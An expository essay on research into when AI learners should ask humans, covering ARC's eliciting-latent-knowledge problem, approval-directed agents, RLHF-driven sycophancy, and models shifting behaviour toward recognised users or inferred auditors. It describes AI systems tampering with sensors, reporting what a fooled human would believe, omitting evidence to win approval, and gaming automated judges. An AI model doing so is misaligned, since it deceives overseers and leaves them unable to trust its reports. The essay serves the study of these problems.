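When only the outcome matters, the learner can compare the cost of a question with the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the learner is right if it acts alone, *w* the cost of a wrong action and *c* the cost of asking. Acting alone costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average. If the answer always prevents the mistake, asking costs *c*, so the learner should ask when

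*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold is the only one that minimizes expected cost for a learner with calibrated probabilities. The paper treats the person's decision as correct, so in this example a wrong payment is one the manager would have rejected. If such a payment costs 400 and a question costs 5, the threshold is 1 − 5/400 = 0.9875, and the assistant should ask whenever it thinks the chance of rejection is above 1.25%.

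If a payment the manager would have rejected costs 400 and asking costs 5, an assistant that correctly expects the manager to reject 5% of payments should ask, because paying without asking would cost an average of 0.05 × 400 = 20. Another assistant wrongly expects a rejection rate of only 0.5%, so it estimates the average cost at 2 and pays without asking. The true average is still 20, so it loses 15 more per payment than if it had asked, or 1,500 over 100 payments.

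DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in *p* raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. The second assistant overestimates its accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. If it overestimates by that amount in every case, it will ask only when the true chance of rejection is above 5.75%.

Biases of this kind are common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. The researchers used each model's choices to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but for particular types of case the estimate was as much as 38 points too low or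 27 points too high.

The rule is easy to teach. The researchers trained one model to work through the comparison of costs in writing, using prompts that stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be. The model then chose correctly in almost every case, including on film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training. When the prompts left out the accuracy, it made up a figure and applied the rule to that, and about 84% of its choices were right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) finds the same dependence in theory for a junior model that can hand a task to a stronger one, where the bound on the loss from bad choices depends on how well calibrated the junior model's beliefs are.

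### Learning to defer and learning to ask

An older line of research, learning to defer, trains the learner to choose between deciding a case alone and handing it to an expert, who then decides it alone. The training objective adds up the learner's errors on the cases it keeps, the expert's errors on the cases handed over and, in some versions, a penalty for each handover.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows what this can waste, using an example in which two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four labels is correct. The machine can see one fact and the expert the other, so each can narrow the labels down to two and is right half the time. No rule for dividing the cases between them can raise the expected accuracy above 50%, but if the expert tells the machine the missing fact, the machine is right every time. Similarly, in emergency medicine, doctors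 judging a patient with intestinal bleeding may consider blood-thinning drugs, which a standard risk score omits.

Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative "learning to ask". The learner has one model that works alone and another that also uses the expert's input, which doesn't have to be a verdict. If the expert has time for only 10% of the cases, the best rule is to ask about the 10% where the input is expected to reduce the error most. These may not be the cases where the learner is least sure, since an expert may have nothing to add to a hard case.

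To apply such a rule, a learner has to estimate the benefit of an answer before hearing it. REVOIR, the assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), starts by listing several things the user might want and weighting them by how well they fit the conversation. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answers, works out what it would do after each one, and estimates how much better the result would be. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time. Unlike CToM, which uses a predicted reply to revise a draft, REVOIR uses predicted replies to decide whether to ask for a real one.

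In a simulated kitchen, where the task was to cook for users with unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when given other users' preferences as examples. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for fewer clarifications when users could correct its answer afterwards, because a correction would provide much the same information. More reasoning did not produce the same behaviour in ordinary models. GPT-5.4-mini asked for fewer clarifications as its reasoning effort increased, apparently because it spent the extra effort on composing an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also relied on simulated users, but they made the test somewhat more realistic by giving REVOIR a different model of the user from the one that produced the replies.

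### The trap of asking only when unsure

All these methods skip questions whose answers the learner thinks it can do without, so they can miss the answers that would correct it. A learner that asks only where it expects much information has the same problem. After 1,000 payments, the assistant that expects 0.5% rejections has made about 50 that the manager would have rejected, at a cost of 20,000. Asking every time would have cost 5,000. The assistant's own records contain no sign of these mistakes unless someone discovers a bad payment in another way.

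Too much caution corrects itself. An assistant that expects 5% rejections when the true rate is 0.5% asks about every payment, sees almost nothing but approvals, and lowers its estimate until it stops asking. It asks some unnecessary questions along the way, but the mistake doesn't last indefinitely, the way overconfidence can.

A learner that starts unbiased can still fall into the trap by chance. Suppose the manager would reject 2% of a certain type of payment, so the assistant should keep asking. The assistant estimates the rejection rate with a standard formula, (rejections + 1) / (questions + 2). After 79 approvals in a row, its estimate is 1/81, just below the 1.25% threshold, and it stops asking permanently. The probability of such a run is 0.98⁷⁹, or about 20%. If the true rate were 5%, the probability would be under 2%. The learner is therefore most likely to fall into the trap when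 the true rate is close to the threshold. The loss per payment is smaller in that case, 3 at a 2% rate compared with 15 at 5%, but it continues to accumulate.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove a result of this kind for learners such as a bank, which finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. In their construction, a tenth of applicants belong to a type that shares no features with the others, so the bank can't learn about this type by lending to the others. If this type is only just worth lending to, bad luck with the first few loans may make it look slightly too risky. A bank that always follows its current best estimate then rejects all such applicants and gets no more data about them. Its expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of applicants, even though it keeps learning from everyone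 it accepts.

A learner doesn't always fall into this trap. Jiang and colleagues mention a study of spam filtering in which following the best estimate worked better than a method that deliberately tested some rejected messages. When different types of case share features, answers about one type may correct the learner's estimates for another. Users who see and correct every action, as in one of REVOIR's tests, also give the learner feedback it didn't request.

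A learner that asks where its forecast is least certain can still fall into the trap, because its uncertainty comes from the same model as its mistakes. In an example in *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (2020), a learner that follows this rule finds one boundary between two classes and keeps asking about points close to it. It has no labels from another region but is confident about that region too, so it would ask there only after running out of other points.

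*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) describes a program that learns to label words from a free but unreliable source of labels and an expensive expert. The program consults the expert only when it predicts that the two will disagree. If it predicts agreement, "it never finds out if it was wrong". To address this, Brantley and colleagues make the program predict disagreement everywhere at first, so that its early mistakes lead to unnecessary questions rather than missed ones. Later, they have it also consult the expert on some cases where it predicts agreement.

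*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) shows how many extra questions a learner needs to ask to limit its mistakes. The learner gets the right answer only when it declines to decide a case and asks instead. The paper compares it with the best rule in hindsight, which makes no mistakes and declines as few cases as possible. Over *T* cases, the learner can keep its mistakes to about *T*^μ by declining about *T*^(1−μ) more cases than that rule, for any μ above 0 and up to 1, and no method can improve on this rate in general. For 10,000 payments, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the learner could make about 100 mistakes with 100 extra questions, or about 10 mistakes with 1,000.

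## Predicting approval and predicting what is right

The rules for deciding when to ask treat the teacher's answer as correct. But if the manager would approve a fraudster's invoice, the assistant will pay the fraudster whether it asks or predicts the approval without asking.

Suppose an invoice in a regular supplier's name arrives with an unfamiliar account number. The assistant can compare it with the number on file, but the manager's screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount. The assistant could predict what the manager will say now, which is almost certainly yes. It could predict what the manager would say after thinking for an hour in front of the same screen, when the manager might remember that the company has already paid for this delivery. It could predict what the manager would say after seeing everything the assistant has seen, including both account numbers, which is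 probably no. Or it could predict whether the payment is sound. Even a fully informed manager may get that wrong, because the supplier may really have changed banks.

Some of these predictions are much easier to check than others. The manager's click immediately shows whether the assistant predicted it correctly. To check a prediction of the manager's considered judgement, someone has to give the manager the hour, and for the informed judgement, someone has to show the manager the assistant's evidence and make sure the manager understands it. Whether the payment was sound may become clear weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money, or never. A developer who trains the assistant on past clicks therefore has plenty of data about managers' immediate answers and very little about the rest.

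### The guarded diamond

The problem gets worse when the learner knows things the teacher can't check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this version of the problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

The system's predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose videos people should judge to be good. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

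Developers could try to solve this by adding a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in the others. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

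The argument for concern has four premises:

1. The predictor has the relevant information. If it expects the camera to show a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, it must represent the tampering somehow.
2. People supply the training answers, so developers can train only on cases that people can judge.
3. In those cases the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so they get the same training score.
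4. The system will later find actions whose results people can't judge. In some of those cases the diamond will be gone, and the human simulator will say it is safe.

The developers therefore can't tell from a perfect training record whether they have the direct translator or the human simulator. Mistakes in the training answers would make the simulator more likely. If people misjudge 10 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 answers and a perfect direct translator matches only 990, so training favours the simulator.

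A predictor may not "know" anything in the required sense. The ARC report treats both the predictor and the human mind as Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities, and real neural networks are messier. Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that works in general should also work in this simple case. There is also some evidence from real models. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually find the right answer anyway. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, whereas nobody would know the right answers in the cases that worry ARC.

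Some proposed solutions add training cases that an ordinary observer can't judge. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. A reporter that simulated the fooled observers would get these cases wrong. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, who knows every trick a human operator could think of. This reporter would match all the training answers and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

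AI assistants could teach people that physics. ARC replies that training a network to acquire knowledge may take far fewer resources than any process that also explains the knowledge to people, so people could still know less than the network. Developers could instead search directly for the model of the world that lets people make the best predictions. But that model might have no element that corresponds to "diamond", and people could not then use it to answer the question.

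Another approach is to favour the simpler reporter, since both do equally well in training. The direct translator may be simpler because it can reuse the predictor's work, whereas the human simulator has to model a person's reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains why ARC wasn't satisfied with this. If the predictor represents the world atom by atom, turning its calculations into a statement about a diamond may be more complicated than simulating a person, and a preference for simplicity would then wrongly select the human simulator.

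ARC held a contest for further ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes worth $274,000. In April 2022 Mark Xu put the chance of a complete solution at perhaps one in three. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that even a good reporter would help for long, because a system that suddenly became much more capable might develop concepts the reporter couldn't interpret. ARC rejects a method as soon as anyone can describe a case in which it fails. These counterexamples therefore show that a reporter that agrees with people on every case they can judge may still be wrong about the others, but not that the methods would fail in ordinary use.

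### The case for building on predicted approval

Before the ELK report, Christiano proposed agents designed to rely on predicted approval. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the agent estimates how its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't rate most actions, so one person can oversee many agents. The imagined overseer can also spend hours on a decision, or use powerful computers and a team of assistants, even though the agent decides in a fraction of a second.

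Christiano contrasts this with an agent that pursues a goal. If its developers specify the goal wrongly, such an agent has a reason to hide the mistake so that they don't correct it. An approval-directed agent would instead predict whether the overseer would approve of hiding it, which is easy to do. Arbital's *Act based agents* adds that even an agent with the vaguest understanding of people could guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. Smaller errors should also do less harm. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent should turn out careless rather than hostile, and people would notice.

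The main drawback is that the agent's ability is limited, because it takes only actions that look good to both itself and the overseer. In chess it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano hopes to raise the limit gradually by having each generation of agents help oversee the next.

The agent's choice also depends on the rating scale. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and any other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has an expected rating of 0.01, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead rated waiting 0.995 even when the bridge would have held, and rated driving onto a collapsing bridge 0, the agent would wait. A click on "approve" or "reject" has the same defect as the 0-or-1 scale,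 because a rejection counts the same whether the rejected payment would have lost the company ten dollars or a million.

The proposal depends on which judgement the agent predicts. Arbital's version uses the overseer's judgement after long consideration. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes something closer to an immediate reaction, the rating from 1 to 5 that people would give just after seeing the agent act. Immediate reactions are easier to collect, but people who judge quickly are also easier to fool. Considered judgements may be better, but a person who thinks for long enough may reach surprising conclusions, so Christiano prefers judgements made after a few hours of thought under normal conditions.

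*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 blog post, defends the idea of an agent that judges its plans by a person's present standards. Such an agent can't benefit from planning to deceive the person later, because the person would object to that plan now, whereas an agent that maximises the person's eventual evaluation can benefit from deceiving them. The post compares this to someone who takes pride in being honest and so won't trick an admired friend into praising their honesty. It also identifies two problems. First, no person could inspect the billions of plans the agent might consider, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the person, and the substitute's judgements may drift away from the person's. A commenter points out that nothing then corrects the imagined approval. Second, the imagined person can't evaluate a plan that depends on ideas the real person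 doesn't understand.

The vault illustrates the second problem. An imagined overseer who sees only the video will approve of the fake diamond, however long they think about it. Christiano suggests giving the overseer a way to understand what the agent is thinking and why. That requires the agent to report what it knows, which is the goal of ELK.

An agent that looks for the highest rating may also seek out the overseer's mistakes. Suppose that of 1,000 possible actions, ten are harmful but the overseer mistakenly rates them above all the others. An agent that chose at random would take one of these 1% of the time, while an agent that chose the highest-rated action would always take one. Christiano proposes using the overseer's predicted approval to guide the agent's internal steps too, so that it never looks for such errors. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice quotes the objection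 that the result may be much the same unless someone specifies the calculation that will replace maximisation.

Christiano also recommends sometimes requiring the agent to consult the real overseer when the stakes are high, even if it already knows the answer. This would catch cases in which the agent only thinks it knows, but not a harmful action that the real overseer also approves of.

### Sycophancy

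Language models already provide evidence that approval and accuracy can diverge. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

The measured rate of sycophancy can depend heavily on how researchers define it. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes a common kind of test in which a model answers a question, a simulated user objects, and the researchers count a change of answer as sycophancy. But a model that was unsure of its first answer might reasonably reconsider. The test in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the researchers swap the options, and measures how often at least one wrong opinion from the user changes the answer. *A Rational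 Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research from 2025 that found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases involving medical and mathematical questions, but models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a modest bias among raters into a large one in a model. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives reply *y* with probability

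π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) e^(β*r*(*y*)),

where π₀ is the model before this training, *r* is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees 20% of the time. Raters prefer agreement to correction in two comparisons out of three, which under the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a score difference of 0.69. If all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections another, the trained model agrees 33% of the time at β = 1, 50% at β = 2 and 80% at β = 4. At that point it corrects the user only a fifth of the time, although raters preferred the correction in a third of comparisons.

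The same process helps when raters favour the truth. If they preferred the correction in two comparisons out of three, agreement would fall from 20% to about 1.5% at β = 4. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions accompanied by a user's mistaken belief, generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The reward models gave agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on those prompts and fell on the others. So the ratings contain information about the truth, but on a large minority of prompts they push the model towards the user's mistake.

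Raters may favour agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, but they haven't tested this. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the example the penalty is 0.69, which brings agreement back to the original 20%. To apply the penalty, developers need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' beliefs are false. They can't learn this from the ratings alone.

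Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared what users like with what makes a model accurate. They used different instructions to create three versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement and two sycophantic ones. A fourth, ordinary version had no special instructions. All four answered 53–54% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly when nobody challenged them. On another set, where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9% correct, the ordinary version with 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version with 8.7%. The ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views, including political ones, 72–80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral.

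The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the versions. People found the objective version less respectful than the ordinary one, and on five-point scales they rated it lower for satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). A developer who chose between these two versions by user ratings would have picked the less accurate one. But neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate study, 198 people got feedback on their e-mails, and the quality of the final e-mails didn't differ detectably between versions.

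The policy questions had no agreed right answers, so the participants weren't knowingly choosing falsehoods. They may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement, in which case a more tactful model could be both accurate and popular. Experiments on tone suggest this may be hard. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give warmer replies, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. In a summary of the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say the warmer models were 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs.

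### Hidden information and automated judges

Ratings can also mislead when raters see only part of the situation, as in ARC's vault. Suppose two versions of the payments assistant submit the same 100 invoices, five of which would send money to a fraudster's account. The first version mentions the changed account number in its summary, and the manager rejects those five. The second leaves it out, and the manager approves all 100. Training that rewards approval favours the second version, whether or not the assistant can be said to intend to deceive. The manager's answers also become easier to predict and no longer provide any information about the payments.

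Developers often use a language model instead of a person as the judge, which adds the judge's own errors. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model trains against such a judge. They trained one model to write instructions for another, which answered the questions and stayed unchanged, and used the judge's score for each answer as the reward.

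For the smallest answering model, the judge's average score rose from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10. Human experts, who didn't know which answers came from which version, gave the two versions almost the same ratings, 6.22 and 6.24. Across all three answering models, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions was 45.9% without the instructions and 44.2% with them, even though the judge's scores rose more in those subjects than in any other. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the new answers scored higher with the judge because they had clearer paragraphs and headings. Three other judges not used in the training also gave the new answers higher scores, so checking with a second automated judge might not have revealed the problem.

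Asking a judge for its reasons may not reveal what influenced its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge pairs of answers with made-up dates attached. Swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" changed how often a judge picked the first answer by 9 to 71 percentage points, depending on the judge and the type of text. In most cases the judges never mentioned the date in their explanations.

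In Alazraki and colleagues' experiment, the judge was meant to predict what people would prefer. Human ratings showed that its prediction was wrong and the answers hadn't improved. Such ratings help less against sycophancy, because people may really prefer the agreeable answer.

### Asking the same teacher again

Suppose the manager approves 95% of one type of fraudulent invoice because the screen doesn't show the account number. After 100 answers about these invoices, the assistant's estimate of the approval rate will typically be within about two percentage points of the true rate, and after 10,000 answers, within about 0.2. The assistant gets better at predicting the manager's answers, but the manager still approves 95% of these fraudulent invoices.

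*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument about training data. It attributes sycophancy to what people's comparisons of replies leave out, and concludes that no amount of such data can remove it. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that the damage varies from prompt to prompt, since the correction was favoured on most of their prompts. But where raters favour the mistake, more ratings from the same people will only reinforce that preference in the reward model.

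An assistant that knew about the manager's blind spot could disregard approvals of invoices with changed account numbers. It could discover the blind spot from a supplier's complaint, or from a teacher who can see the account number. Asking this manager about more invoices wouldn't reveal it, because a "yes" from someone who has checked the account number looks the same as a "yes" from someone who has never seen it.

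## How language models infer who is asking and what they want

To predict that a manager will approve a false invoice, the payments assistant needs some idea of who the manager is and how they decide. Language models infer this from the text they receive. Suppose someone at an accounting firm e-mails the assistant an invoice and asks whether it would pay. The assistant might infer that the sender is an auditor, that the auditor hopes to hear "no", and that the invoice is a fake designed to test it. Each of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, the sender may be an auditor who only wants to know whether a genuine bill is due.

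| Inference | What a model can draw on | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | A stated name or job, an e-mail address, memory files, writing style | They ask the model about the user, or train a classifier to read the answer from its internal activity |
| What answer the person wants | Stated views or identity, the person's role, the kind of question | They ask the model which answer the person would prefer, or compare its answers to different people |
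| Whether this is a test | Question formats typical of surveys and exams, an asker whose job is to test AI | They search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test |

Researchers often test whether the asker's identity affects a model's answers by keeping the task the same and changing only the asker. If the answers change, the model may have predicted what that person wants, or it may have learned in training to write differently when certain names appear. A change in the answers doesn't show whether the model intends to please the person.

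### What a name or an e-mail address changes

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether Claude treats people differently on tasks where the user's identity shouldn't matter. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers; invented people with the same employers; celebrities from other fields, such as actors and athletes; and invented members of the US public. Claude ran in Claude Code, where it could read the user's e-mail address and a memory file with the person's name and employer or job.

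The researchers first checked whether Claude could connect these details with what it knew. When a user asked what it knew about them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61–71% of the famous people. It sometimes hedged that the user might only share the famous person's name, and hedged more when it had only an e-mail address.

Each identity was then used in four tasks of about 100 items. In the first, Claude chose what to do in a dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who wasn't on the approved list, and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. In the second, it estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question without attempting it. In the third, it graded an AI assistant's reply from 1 to 10. In the fourth, it responded to requests that might or might not be harmful, and another model, which couldn't see who the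 user was, judged how suspicious and how helpful the response was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the third task and Claude Sonnet 5 did the others.

The average effects were small. Claude gave well-known AI people lower confidence estimates than it gave members of the public, by 1.4 percentage points for its own actions and 1.5 points for the exam questions, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points when stating its confidence in the dilemmas and by 10 points on the borderline requests. The invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the name and the employer seem to matter. Fame alone doesn't explain the results, because celebrities from other fields changed Claude's confidence by only 0.24 points in a repeat of the first task with reasoning switched off.

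The effects were much larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to respond with suspicion to her borderline requests, but 14 points more likely to do so with the linguist Emily Bender. It refused requests outright about as often for well-known people in AI as for everyone else. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment, and think the effects are almost certainly an accident of training.

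Zhong and colleagues ranked 280 people by the size of their effects. Only 23 were well-known safety researchers, but they took the top five places and eight of the top ten. A few people would stand out by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why so many of them were safety researchers. Safety-related identities also took eight of the top ten places on another company's model, GLM-5.2, but in a different order. On that model, Eliezer Yudkowsky came first, an invented person with an address at the safety organisation Redwood Research came second, and Askell came 45th.

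The researchers also compared Askell with four invented people, two with Anthropic addresses and two with Gmail addresses, on 24 models from six families. Askell received lower confidence than the Gmail users from 22 of the 24 models, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. She received lower grades from 21 or 22 models, depending on how the researchers presented the text, and the difference was significant for about half. This is good evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to Claude. But it concerns one person, and the GLM-5.2 results suggest that other names might have larger effects on other models.

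The models' written reasoning shows little of this. In 14,066 of the Claude trials, an automated judge found that the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% and a possible test in 1.5%. The researchers could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. Switching the reasoning off barely changed Askell's effect on Claude's confidence, so the reasoning probably isn't the main cause of that effect. In the 24-model comparison, some older models mentioned the user far more often, including GLM-4.6 in 64% of cases. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%, although Gemini 3.5 Flash did in 63%.

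These experiments show that models recognise some users and behave differently towards them, but not that they predict what those users want. Claude may express less confidence to Askell because it expects her to value caution, or because her name is associated with text about how little AI systems know about themselves. The study measured Claude's estimates but not whether they became more accurate. A small pilot found no effect of identity on tasks with clearer right answers, such as judging whether another model had cheated.

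### Writing style and internal user models

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude the user's identity in plain text and didn't test whether it could recognise people by their writing style. Style can affect a model's output without the model identifying the author. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers varied a gender-associated language feature in a set of requests and signed them with men's or women's names. The language feature affected the output, but the names had no effect.

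The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. The best probes identified the language feature with more than 97.5% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The model therefore had some internal information about the name that apparently didn't affect its output, so finding an attribute inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

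A successful probe may not even show that the model has inferred anything. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), researchers trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activity of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Accuracy reached 94–98%. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same attributes almost as well from short sequences of words and letters in the conversations, without using a language model's activity at all:

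| Attribute | Probe of the model | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

Language models wrote these conversations while playing users with particular attributes, so the text contained clues to those attributes by design. The probes may have picked up the wording rather than an inference about the user. Garg stresses that the model may still have a user model, but these scores can't establish that it does. A better test would use conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away.

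Probes that work on artificial conversations may also fail on real ones. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on sentences in which users introduced themselves. Holmov and colleagues trained similar probes on requests that began with a statement about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98–0.99 on more requests of the same kind but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70–0.72 there. On natural conversations, the probes were scored against the model's own belief about the user, so a high score means that the probe can read that belief, whether or not it is true.

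Holmov and colleagues then changed the beliefs by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction their method had linked to a particular attribute. In Llama-3.1-8B, this switched 78% of the model's answers about that attribute to the intended value, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. The edit was imprecise and also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. Changing the model's belief about a user's intentions also affected how often it refused requests. These interventions are stronger evidence than probes alone that a user model affects behaviour, although the researchers tested only three fairly small models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces one such inference, of a user's gender from an interest in lifting weights, to individual units inside a model, but leaves a fuller study to later work.

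### The answer the asker seems to want

Researchers often measure a model's politics by giving it a questionnaire, and the results usually place leading models on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much this result depends on who seems to be asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models to two political quizzes and 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The Pew data include respondents' party leanings, so the researchers could calculate whether a model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

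They then took the 500 Pew questions on which the parties differed most and added one sentence before each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same. Without the added sentence, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. Adding the sentence lowered this share by 28–62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six models were then closer to Republicans on most questions.

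| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats (range over six models) | How often models expect the asker to want the Democrat-coded answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left on the researchers' main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already respond to an unidentified asker as if that person wants a left-leaning answer, so adding the words "progressive Democrat" changes their answers little.

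A ceiling effect could produce the same asymmetry. If a model is closer to Democrats on 75% of the questions, that share can rise by only 25 points but can fall by 75. The progressive sentence raised the share by 10–17 points out of a possible 23–30, and the conservative one lowered it by 28–62 out of a possible 70–77. As fractions of the possible change, the two effects are much closer in size. A model that leans left but assumes nothing about the asker could also show this pattern if it adjusted to whatever identity the asker stated.

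Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling fits their results, but argue that a fixed ideology doesn't. The models that started furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80, whereas a model with firm left-wing views should resist a conservative asker. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about zero to 0.98. Some of the correlation may also be arithmetic, because if every model ended up at the same point on the right, those that started further left would have moved further.

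To measure the expected answer more directly, the researchers asked each model which option "the person asking this question wants to hear" before it answered each of the 30 most partisan questions. When the asker's identity wasn't stated, the models picked the Democrat-coded option 75% of the time and the Republican-coded one 11% of the time.

These self-reports are weak evidence of what happens when nobody asks for them. The question presupposes that the asker wants a particular answer, and a model may attribute its own preferred answer to the asker. A model's account of its reasons can also differ from the process that produced its answer, so Törnberg and Schimmel treat the reports only as evidence of how models respond to the prompt. A further test fits their explanation less well. When the models were asked who the likely asker was, 94% of their 353 descriptions named a researcher, pollster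 or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format. But the models placed this person at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 for very liberal to 7 for very conservative, close to the midpoint.

The effect of the conservative sentence is therefore much better established than the reason for it. The models may have predicted what a conservative wants to hear, or they may have treated the sentence partly as an instruction to answer as a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel think both probably contributed. They didn't compare the models' predictions with what real conservatives want. Someone who mentions their politics and then asks for "your view" may want an answer that hasn't been adjusted to suit them. If so, a model that adjusts its answer has wrongly predicted what they want.

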